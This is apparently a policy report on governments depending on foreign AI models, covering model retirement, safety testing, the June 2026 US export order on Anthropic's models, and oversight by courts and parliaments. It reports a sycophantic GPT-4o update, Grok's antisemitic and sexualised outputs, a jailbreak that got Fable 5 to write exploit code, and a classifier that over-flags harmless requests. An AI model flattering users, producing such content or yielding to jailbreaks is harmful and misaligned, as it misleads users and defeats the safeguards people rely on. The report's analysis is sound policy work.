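xAI's Grok failed in public three times in 2025 and early 2026. In May 2025 it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X, the social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, reversed it and began to publish its prompts. In July Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and removed an update that had been active for 16 hours, which included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, from ordinary photographs. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

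xAI could make all these repairs itself because it had trained the model, wrote the system prompt and owned the social network. Governments mostly acted as regulators. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts in July 2025. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, while Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

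Governments that were buying Grok seemed less worried. In July 2025, within a week of the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. El Salvador announced in December that it would bring Grok to more than a million pupils in state schools. In January 2026, during the scandal over the images, the American defence secretary said Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

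This calm is defensible. xAI said the July fault was separate from the underlying model, so a ministry whose integrator wrote its own system prompt would probably not have been affected. But a ministry that gives people the standard chatbot gets every change the developer makes to it, good or bad. Whether a similar fault would reach El Salvador's pupils depends largely on who writes the system prompt for the version they use.

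### When the model changes or disappears

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. Maltese residents with free subscriptions would be exposed to any similar update. An integrator can avoid unexpected changes like this by choosing a dated version of a model, which the developer leaves unchanged until retiring it.

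Retirement comes quickly, and the notice depends on the host:

- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. After that, requests to the old model fail.
- AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives at least six months' notice for models that arrived on its Bedrock service before 7 September 2026, but the developer may raise the price for the last three months or more.
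- For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days. Most models get six months.
- Microsoft normally sets the retirement date 18 months after launch and sends a notice at least 60 days before it. It grants no extensions, and it can retire a model faster if it finds a security problem.

GOV.UK Chat shows how short these periods are for a public service. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the chatbot's official record from October 2025, lists its model as Claude Sonnet 4. AWS announced the model's retirement on 14 April 2026, a month before the chatbot's official launch, and switched the model off on 14 October. The chatbot must have moved to another model by then, so the 90% accuracy figure, published in March, may describe a model that nobody can use on Bedrock any more.

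The asylum tools raise the same doubt. Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and scheduled the last for retirement on 1 October. Unless the Home Office has a special arrangement, its tools should by now be running on another model, and we could infer little about that model from the 9% and 22% failure rates.

Microsoft automatically moves customers on most standard Azure deployments to the replacement model. Customers can turn this off, but their service then stops when the old model retires. For a benefits office, an outage is arguably safer because it forces somebody to act. An assistant that keeps running on a new model may give caseworkers different answers for months before anyone tests it.

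The notice may not reach the ministry. Microsoft emails the subscription owner, which for the labour ministry would be the integrator. Anthropic emails customers of its own programming interface but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

No agency seems to have published what retesting costs, but the British sample allows a rough estimate of the staff time. Suppose the labour ministry tests 1,084 answers, and two specialists each spend ten minutes marking every one. That would take about 360 hours, or nearly ten weeks for one full-time employee, which is longer than 60 days. A smaller test would be cheaper, but with only 100 questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% could easily be chance. The British team also uses a language model to mark answers, which saves a lot of time, though people still have to check that it marks them well.

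The ministry would have to repeat much of this work each time the model changes, perhaps once a year. It should budget for that before it signs the contract, which should require the integrator to pass on retirement notices immediately.

### What AI security institutes test

A national AI security institute has skilled testers and no stake in the sale, and Britain's already tests Anthropic's models. But such institutes mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around the developer's safeguards. They usually test the model before an integrator has added a system prompt, documents and filters, and a test at that stage could not have found the labour ministry's outdated page.

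GOV.UK Chat is an exception, because the British institute helped to test the finished service by trying to make the chatbot produce answers outside its intended use. The institute's tests and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, with the caveat that nobody could guarantee every such attempt would fail. The Government Digital Service and experts from other departments, who know the rules on tax and childcare much better than a security institute does, were responsible for accuracy.

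The British institute cannot order a developer to correct anything, and it depends on developers for early access to their models. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have both described fixing weaknesses that the British and American institutes found. A developer has a strong interest in fixing a flaw that makes its safeguards useless everywhere, but much less interest in correcting wrong answers about one country's benefit rules.

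A shared set of test questions would help more with ordinary accuracy. CitizenQuery-UK tests how well models answer the public's questions about government. The ODI, a British institute that researches data, has released its code and data and plans to add Welsh. Another country could copy the method, but it would need its own questions and its own experts to check the answers.

The institutes could help small countries most by testing models in their languages. In 2025 institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The languages included Swahili and Telugu, but not Icelandic or Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language.

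## Who can withdraw access, and what happens when they do?

A ministry can stop using a model that it cannot get corrected, and the developer can stop supplying the model if it discovers misuse. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the ministry's behaviour, as it did in June 2026 for every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models.

### How access ends

The developer can close the account. The labour ministry's integrator holds the account, so a dispute between Anthropic and the integrator over an unpaid bill could also stop the assistant.

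The host can stop serving the customer. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit under its terms of service, but Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from doing the same.

A licence can lapse because the contract runs out or the developer retires the model. The home government can forbid the developer to supply a product abroad or to deal with a particular customer. The ministry can also decide to stop using the model, however the developer delivers it. The developer's and home government's power to end access depends on whose computers run the model.

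| Delivery | Account closure | Host's refusal | Lapsed licence | Home government's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computers | Developer, at once | Developer is the host | Developer switches the model off | Works through the developer |
| Third party's cloud | Developer, with the cloud company's help | Cloud company, at once | Cloud company removes the model | Works through the developer or the cloud company |
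| Cloud in buyer's country | As for any cloud | Whoever administers the machines | As for any cloud | Works if it binds the developer or whoever runs the machines |
| Air-gapped | No account to close | An outside operator can withdraw its staff | Model keeps running unless it has a built-in expiry | Ends updates and support, not the copy in use |
| Open-weight, buyer's machines | No account to close | Buyer is the host | Developer can only sue | Can prevent later releases, not remove existing copies |

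Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Its developer can take the files off its website, but the ministry and everyone else who downloaded them will still have their copies. If the ministry rents the model from a cloud company, that company can cut off the ministry's access, but the ministry can then run the same model somewhere else.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity.

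Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* listed foreign governments among those the order blocked.

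The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it.

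The two explanations fit together, since a jailbreak matters more if foreign spies can use it. But a worry about China and Russia does not obviously justify denying access to Canada and Japan. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner.

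People on each side also disagree about what happened before the release. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in which account was believed.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

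Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. This turned up a few vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code.

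Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. However, other researchers could repeat them on models already available. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

The government's best argument is probably that more safeguards could fail. If somebody got past one within three days, an official might reasonably fear that somebody else would get past the rest. Anthropic concedes that at some point people will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The model underneath Fable 5 is Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

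The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence should be required to recall a model. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to meet the standard applied to Fable 5, new releases would essentially stop. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so foreign customers got back a slightly more cautious product. They had no part in the negotiations that preceded its return.

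### An untested legal power

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security. It also used a rule that lets it notify a company by letter that the company needs a licence for particular goods. Commerce can send such a letter without public consultation, and the requirement applies only to the company that receives it.

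It is unclear whether the law covers this. Using Claude from abroad normally means sending text to a data centre and getting text back, without the model itself leaving. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

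Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office called the order a significant new application of export controls to AI. Commerce lifted the controls less than two weeks after the letter, so the lawsuit may never produce a ruling, and the department can use the same power again without a court having ruled on it.

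### A return in stages

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could use the model even though the Canadian government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

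Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and the company promised to restore it on the big cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed its international partners with the US government. So foreign governments did not regain access to Mythos 5, the model that mattered most for cyber defence, when the legal ban ended.

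Anthropic also set out four commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
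- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments is to a foreign customer, but the second could affect one. If Anthropic caught a foreign ministry misusing Claude on a large scale, the U.S. government might learn of it before the ministry's own parliament did.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June also tied access to Anthropic's behaviour. The letter's last paragraph, quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, lets Commerce reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". A ministry in Tokyo or Warsaw could therefore lose a model because Anthropic broke a promise to somebody else. The ministry cannot enforce that promise or check whether Anthropic is keeping it.

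### Which governments lost access?

Every government outside the United States lost access to Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. No government is known to have lost a public service. GOV.UK Chat should have kept running if it used an older Claude model.

Fewer governments had Mythos, and reports about them conflict. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed NATO and ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off. But the article also said Anthropic was still discussing access with ENISA a few days earlier. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* described only an offer. Most likely, ENISA was about to get access when the order blocked it.

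Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that Australian security agencies got a preview version of Mythos about two weeks before the order and had not regained access by early July. But the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reported that several companies kept the older preview throughout. Anthropic would not comment, so it is not clear why some users kept the preview and others apparently did not. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said only that it was working with the United States and other partners on the implications of frontier models.

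Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but this gave Britain no power over their release or withdrawal. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not confirm this. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that Downing Street had asked for an exemption and that a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one.

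Other governments mostly talked about dependence:

- Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder.
- An assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates told Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help to set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".
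- Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that export controls and geopolitics would keep shaping access to frontier models, and that the country would use several providers.

Leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed a less drastic system. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* described a scheme that would let allied countries or their companies use the most advanced American models. Washington would presumably still decide which countries counted as allies.

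### From an order to a request

OpenAI had similar trouble with its next release, GPT-5.6, although this time the government issued no order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to limit the launch. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

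OpenAI agreed. The next day it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

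A foreign ministry has even less protection against a request than against an export order. An order is a legal act that somebody can challenge in court, as Legion did. A developer that agrees to a request is making a business decision, and customers on the waiting list have no obvious claim against anyone.

By July the White House was reportedly also choosing customers for specialist cyber models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their lists of partners. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate, since developers have good reason to volunteer after what happened to Fable 5. If CNBC is right, allied agencies that use OpenAI's cyber models depend on both OpenAI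 and the White House for access, but have a contract only with OpenAI.

Allies got more access later in the year. Techzine reported in September that ENISA had obtained Mythos 5, for defensive use only, after months of negotiation. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that Britain's institute had not received it before its release and that ENISA did not have it either. A government can therefore have access to a model but remain one version behind, which is a handicap in cyber defence if attackers have something newer.

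By the end of 2026, Commerce did not appear to have reimposed controls on either model, but it still could. The president's executive order of 2 June expressly creates no licensing system, but it does call for a classified process to judge models' cyber abilities and decide which ones deserve special attention. If that process stays classified, a foreign ministry cannot find out before signing whether the model it wants is likely to be restricted.

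### The prosecutor's email

Unlike export controls, which restrict a product, sanctions restrict dealings with named people and organisations, whatever the product. The best-known recent example involves an international court and ordinary office software, so it is only indirect evidence about governments and AI models.

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that the US government could switch off an institution's email.

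Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It thus denied cutting off the court, a different claim from the Associated Press's, but did not deny that Khan had lost his account.

It is still disputed whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court's own administrators did so to protect everyone else's service. Microsoft's statement is consistent with either. The answer matters for responsibility, but it made little practical difference to Khan. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

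### Why a cut-off is a blunt tool

If the labour ministry's 500 caseworkers send a million requests a month and each answer saves one minute, the assistant saves about 16,700 hours a month, the working time of roughly 110 people. If the ministry left that many posts unfilled and then lost the assistant for 19 days, as users lost Fable 5, it would need more than 10,000 extra hours of staff time, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

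A developer that wants to stop two dishonest caseworkers must therefore consider what a suspension would do to the other 498 and to everyone whose claims they handle. The ministry knows this, so a threat to close the account over a minor breach is not very believable. The developer must also consider its other foreign customers, who may conclude that they could lose access too.

Dependence restrains the ministry as well. If its procedures rely on one model, it will probably put up with higher prices or inconvenient changes before it leaves. It may also hesitate to report its own staff's misuse to a company that could respond by suspending the service.

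A cut-off is also easy to evade if the customer has alternatives. Mali's authorities moved their surveillance system to other models after Anthropic banned the accounts. Customers can evade an order from the developer's home government in the same way. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that American controls cannot reach them. If an order drives customers to those models, the United States loses influence and American developers lose whatever ability they had to see misuse.

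A developer can also take narrower measures, such as suspending one user, blocking one kind of request, or sending suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5's classifier does. But it can't suspend one user if they all share a single unlabelled account, because it can't tell them apart. In June, Anthropic similarly could not tell users apart by nationality.

More precise targeting would not always help foreign buyers, however. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If another order came, Anthropic might be able to cut off only foreigners. In June, American companies lost the models too and campaigned to get them back. A shutdown that affected only foreigners would probably provoke fewer complaints in Washington and could last longer.

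### What a buyer can do about it

A second supplier helps only if the ministry has already tested the other model and the integrator can switch to it quickly. If both suppliers are American, the arrangement protects against a decision by one company but much less against one by the US government. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were both under restrictions in the last week of June.

A second supplier also weakens developer oversight. Each company sees only part of the ministry's traffic, so neither can easily spot misuse spread across both. If one developer suspends the ministry for abuse, the ministry could switch to the other's model the same day. The two developers could tell each other about suspensions, but their confidentiality terms might forbid it, and the ministry would surely resist a clause allowing it.

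A notice period helps a ministry when a developer decides to withdraw access for commercial reasons. The ministry could reasonably ask for six months' notice if the developer ends the contract without a breach, which is enough time to test a replacement. A notice clause would not have helped in June, because a contract cannot oblige a company to break an export order. The contract could at least require the developer to give a refund, hand over the ministry's data and apply for a licence on the ministry's behalf.

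If an interior ministry were using a model to round up dissidents, a six-month notice period would oblige the developer to help for another six months. The notice clause therefore needs an exception for serious misuse, and the parties have to agree who decides when it applies. An outside arbitrator who could rule within a few days would be fairer than letting the developer decide, though the service should stay suspended until the ruling if lives were at risk.

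Local hosting in the ministry's capital would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order covered exports to every country and access by every foreigner. An air-gapped copy would have kept working, but the developer would have had to send the model's parameters abroad to provide one. That is much more clearly an export than remote use is, so the ministry might not get a licence. If it did, the developer could no longer monitor the model or switch it off.

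Open-weight models give the buyer the most protection against losing access and the developer the least control, so all the monitoring is left to the ministry. That is acceptable where there is a strong inspector and the courts are independent. In the monarchy with the air base, the foreign developer may have been the only outsider able to object.

Some politicians want their country to train its own model. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead a team to do it for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He also warned against relying on Chinese open-source models. Britain might be able to train a good model for its public services on that budget, but probably not one that competes with Mythos. The minister preferred to invest in areas such as chips, where Britain could make things other countries need. That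 would give Britain something to bargain with, but it wouldn't provide a replacement model if access were withdrawn.

Singapore's digital ministry told parliament that only a small share of uses, such as cybersecurity and advanced research, really need a frontier model, and that capable models already exist for most other uses. This suggests that governments could use less advanced models for many services, including an assistant that explains benefit rules. If the labour ministry had used an older Claude model for its assistant, the June order would not have affected it. However, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule does not cover older models, so the company may keep less evidence of misuse. It will also retire those models sooner.

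The labour ministry's most useful precaution may be to keep its guidance in a form that caseworkers can search without the assistant, and to have them work without it for one day every month or so. This takes some time but doesn't reduce the developer's ability to monitor or suspend the service. It also makes a suspension less harmful to claimants, and therefore a more believable threat when somebody in the ministry is misusing the model.

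## Who outside the contract can check the deployment?

In most countries, unlike the monarchy with the air base, the developer, parliament, auditors, regulators, courts and the press can all object to what the government does with a model. Apart from the developer, none of these institutions signed the contract, and most have never seen it. Their legal powers come mainly from their own country's law, which has much less force abroad.

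| Who | Can demand | From whom | Limit at the border | Limit under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Testimony, documents | Ministers; people and firms in the country | Cannot compel an executive who stays abroad | Often only a special committee sees secret material |
| Audit office | Files, accounts | The ministry, sometimes its contractors | No right to enter a developer's offices abroad | May audit secret work but publish little |
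| Data protection authority | Information, changes to how data is used | The ministry, integrator and host; sometimes the developer | Needs foreign help to inspect or collect a fine | National security exemptions |
| Court | Evidence, a binding decision | The parties to a case | State immunity; trouble enforcing judgments | Government may withhold evidence |
| Journalist or campaign group | Official records | Public bodies | Each country's law covers only its own agencies | Refusals and redactions |
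| Affected person | Her own data, reasons, an appeal | The ministry | Few claims against a foreign developer | May never learn that there was a model |

### Parliaments, auditors and regulators

A parliament's power over a foreign company depends a lot on who is in the country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear before a committee of British MPs. The committee then learned that an American app developer who was suing Facebook was visiting London, and made him hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The parliament overseeing the labour ministry could summon the AI developer's local sales manager, who would know about the contract but perhaps not much about the model, so it would probably learn more from the minister.

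An audit office can find errors without approaching the developer. Auditors could take a random sample of the labour ministry's refusals and check each against the current earnings limit. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong refusal. The auditors would need the integrator's logs only to find the cause.

Auditors can also find out what a government is running. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 Dutch government organisations had 433 AI systems, some of them experiments. Only about 5% were in the country's public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using.

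But auditors usually start from spending, and some of these deals, perhaps including Rwanda's, involve little or none. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the British campaign group Privacy International reports that officials at Britain's technology department call their arrangements with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further. That description may be accurate, but rules on tendering and publishing contracts generally apply to procurement.

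A data protection authority can sometimes act directly against the developer. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with better privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI has since set up an Irish company, so Ireland's authority would now lead most such cases in the EU. Each country's own authority still supervises its ministries. These authorities can act only where personal data is involved. The labour ministry's assistant rejects questions with identifying details, so its wrong answer about partial benefit might give the regulator nothing to investigate.

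### What a public register reveals

Britain's public register of government algorithms includes a record of GOV.UK Chat. Outsiders could learn from it the name of the model, the host and how long the government keeps people's questions, which is more than anyone has published about most of the foreign deployments. The record went out of date when Amazon retired that model from its cloud.

Departments have been slow to fill the register. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025, although central departments were already supposed to be using it. Security agencies do not have to list their systems.

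Few other countries have got that far. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI somewhere in government. Six had an open algorithm register, 11 audited systems after launch, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. The data mostly covers 2023 and 2024, so some countries may have improved since. Neither the United States nor Germany took part in the survey.

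### Two supreme courts

Foreigners persecuted with the help of American technology had a small chance of suing the supplier in a US federal court until 23 June 2026, when the Supreme Court almost eliminated it. The case began in 2011, when members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued Cisco. They alleged that it had built customised surveillance software for the Chinese authorities, who used it to find and torture them. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the justices held by six votes to three that courts cannot create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. They also held that a separate law on torture does not cover aiding and abetting.

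Scheffer argues in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that American companies can now help repressive governments with little fear of federal lawsuits. He joined a brief on the losing side, but the three dissenting justices also thought the ruling shut out virtually every future claimant under the statute. Scheffer notes that state and foreign courts remain possible routes. Even without the ruling, a dissident tracked by foreign police using a frontier model would have had a harder case than the Falun Gong members who sued Cisco, because the developer would usually have sold a general-purpose product rather than a custom surveillance system.

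A month later, a UK Supreme Court ruling made it easier to sue a foreign state in Britain. Two Bahraini activists living in Britain allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with spyware from about 2011. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), three of the five judges held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, so Bahrain has no immunity. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, wherever the effects occur.

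The exception covers only death, personal injury and damage to property. It might help an exile in London who suffered psychiatric harm after a foreign agency used a model to break into her laptop, but probably not if the agency had only fed her public posts to a model in its own capital. A claimant who wins may still not be paid. Lawfare reports that in 2026 a Saudi dissident became the first victim to win a British judgment against a foreign state over spyware, but by then Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case.

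### A complaint that crosses borders

Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, each of the 52 participating countries has a National Contact Point, an office that tries to mediate complaints and can make recommendations. OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) explains that anyone from any country may complain about a company operating in or from a participating country. A Rwandan teacher could therefore complain to the American contact point about Anthropic.

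The contact points received a record 120 complaints in 2025. Of the cases they closed that year, they had accepted 86% of those from campaign groups but only 39% of those from individuals. The teacher would therefore be wise to find an organisation to help her.

A complaint to Canada's National Contact Point about Genetec, a Canadian maker of surveillance software, indicates what a complainant could expect. In December 2024 a human rights group alleged that Iranian distributors were selling Genetec's product to the Iranian government. Genetec replied that it had left the Iranian market in 2018 and that the distributors were impostors. *Canada's National Contact Point Final Statement* (2025) explains that the office was not in a position to do in-depth fact-finding. The office found the main allegation insufficiently substantiated and made no finding on whether Genetec had followed the OECD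 guidelines, but it recommended that the company put its human rights commitment into one public document. *Canada's National Contact Point Follow Up Statement* (2026) records that Genetec published one and that the office closed the case in March 2026, 15 months after the group made its allegation.

Some complaints lead to a finding against the company. Privacy International, Bahrain Watch and others complained about alleged sales to Bahrain by Gamma International, which made the FinFisher spyware. In 2015 the British contact point found that Gamma had violated the guidelines, according to Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation* (2015). The activists in the British lawsuit also blame a FinFisher product. They learned of the spyware in 2014, and 12 years later they have won only the right to continue with their claim.

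The OECD's 2026 guidance on responsible AI should make it easier to argue that a developer did too little to check a customer. But a contact point cannot order a company to do anything, and it deals with the company's conduct, so the ministry that misused the model would not have to answer to it.

### The Intercept's lawsuit

Journalists uncovered Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 through leaks and inside sources. The Intercept, an American news site, instead sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of documents on contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the government had blacked out much of the text (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

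One clause called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI said the clause came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. However, the records request had asked only for final contracts, and the released documents were not marked as drafts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final one. He promised the correct document but gave no date. A later contract, for classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text.

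OpenAI's account may well be true, since buyers often ask for things that suppliers refuse. But the public could not check it, even after a successful lawsuit in a country with a strong disclosure law.

Foreigners can also use the US Freedom of Information Act, but it covers records held by US agencies, which would not normally include a contract between Anthropic and a foreign ministry. A reporter would have to rely on the buying country's law. Rwanda has had an access to information law since 2013, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets. A Rwandan journalist could at least use it to ask for the memorandum.

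### Sofi's argument about Rwanda

In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?* (2026), Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that Rwanda is bound by the dependence the memorandum creates, not by the memorandum itself. Sofi points out that government developers are learning to work with Claude Code, using credits from Anthropic, while the health ministry designs its procedures around Claude. Each step may be reasonable, but together they make it hard for Rwanda to leave Anthropic. If Anthropic then retires a model, raises its prices or changes how it handles data, it is unclear who could insist on better terms. No rule anywhere required a parliament, international body or civil society group to review the deal first.

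He objects that deals like Rwanda's are normal, but he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He calls Rwanda's decision a "calculated bet", expects real benefits from it and thinks Anthropic's safety commitments are better than most.

The claim about review is nearly right. Rwanda requires certificates for storing personal data abroad, but a government agency issues them, and they don't cover prices or the retirement of models. The claim about dependence was premature, because Sofi was writing a month after the signing, when neither party had described what the health ministry would do with Claude. He also states that the agreement has no provisions for a change in Anthropic's commercial strategy. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the text, and that lends support to his case for disclosure.

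Sofi compares the deal with clinical trials, where an ethics board must protect patients who are not party to the agreement between a drug company and a health ministry. The comparison fits some of Rwanda's possible projects. If Claude helped a nurse decide whom to screen for cervical cancer, patients would bear the risk of an experimental tool, and a board could ask how often it missed someone who needed screening. The comparison fits poorly for lesson plans and software development because they have no comparable patients. Ethics boards also don't normally review a supplier's future prices, so one would not have addressed the dependence that worries Sofi most.

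Requiring a review also doesn't guarantee that one happens. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic, and the letter recording the hospital's ethical approval was apparently written after the test. The families sued in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, and Pfizer settled in 2011. Since the Cisco ruling, families with a similar claim would probably have to sue somewhere else.

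His other comparison is with Huawei, the Chinese company that built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Some governments now find those networks too expensive to replace. Changing an AI model is much cheaper than replacing thousands of antennas. GOV.UK Chat's software can accept new models, and Rwanda's developers could build theirs the same way. But a network generally keeps running for a while if its manufacturer stops cooperating, whereas a hosted model can stop within minutes, as Fable 5 did in June. Rwanda's dependence on Anthropic is therefore easier to escape than dependence on Huawei, but more dangerous if access ends suddenly.

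### May a government simply choose?

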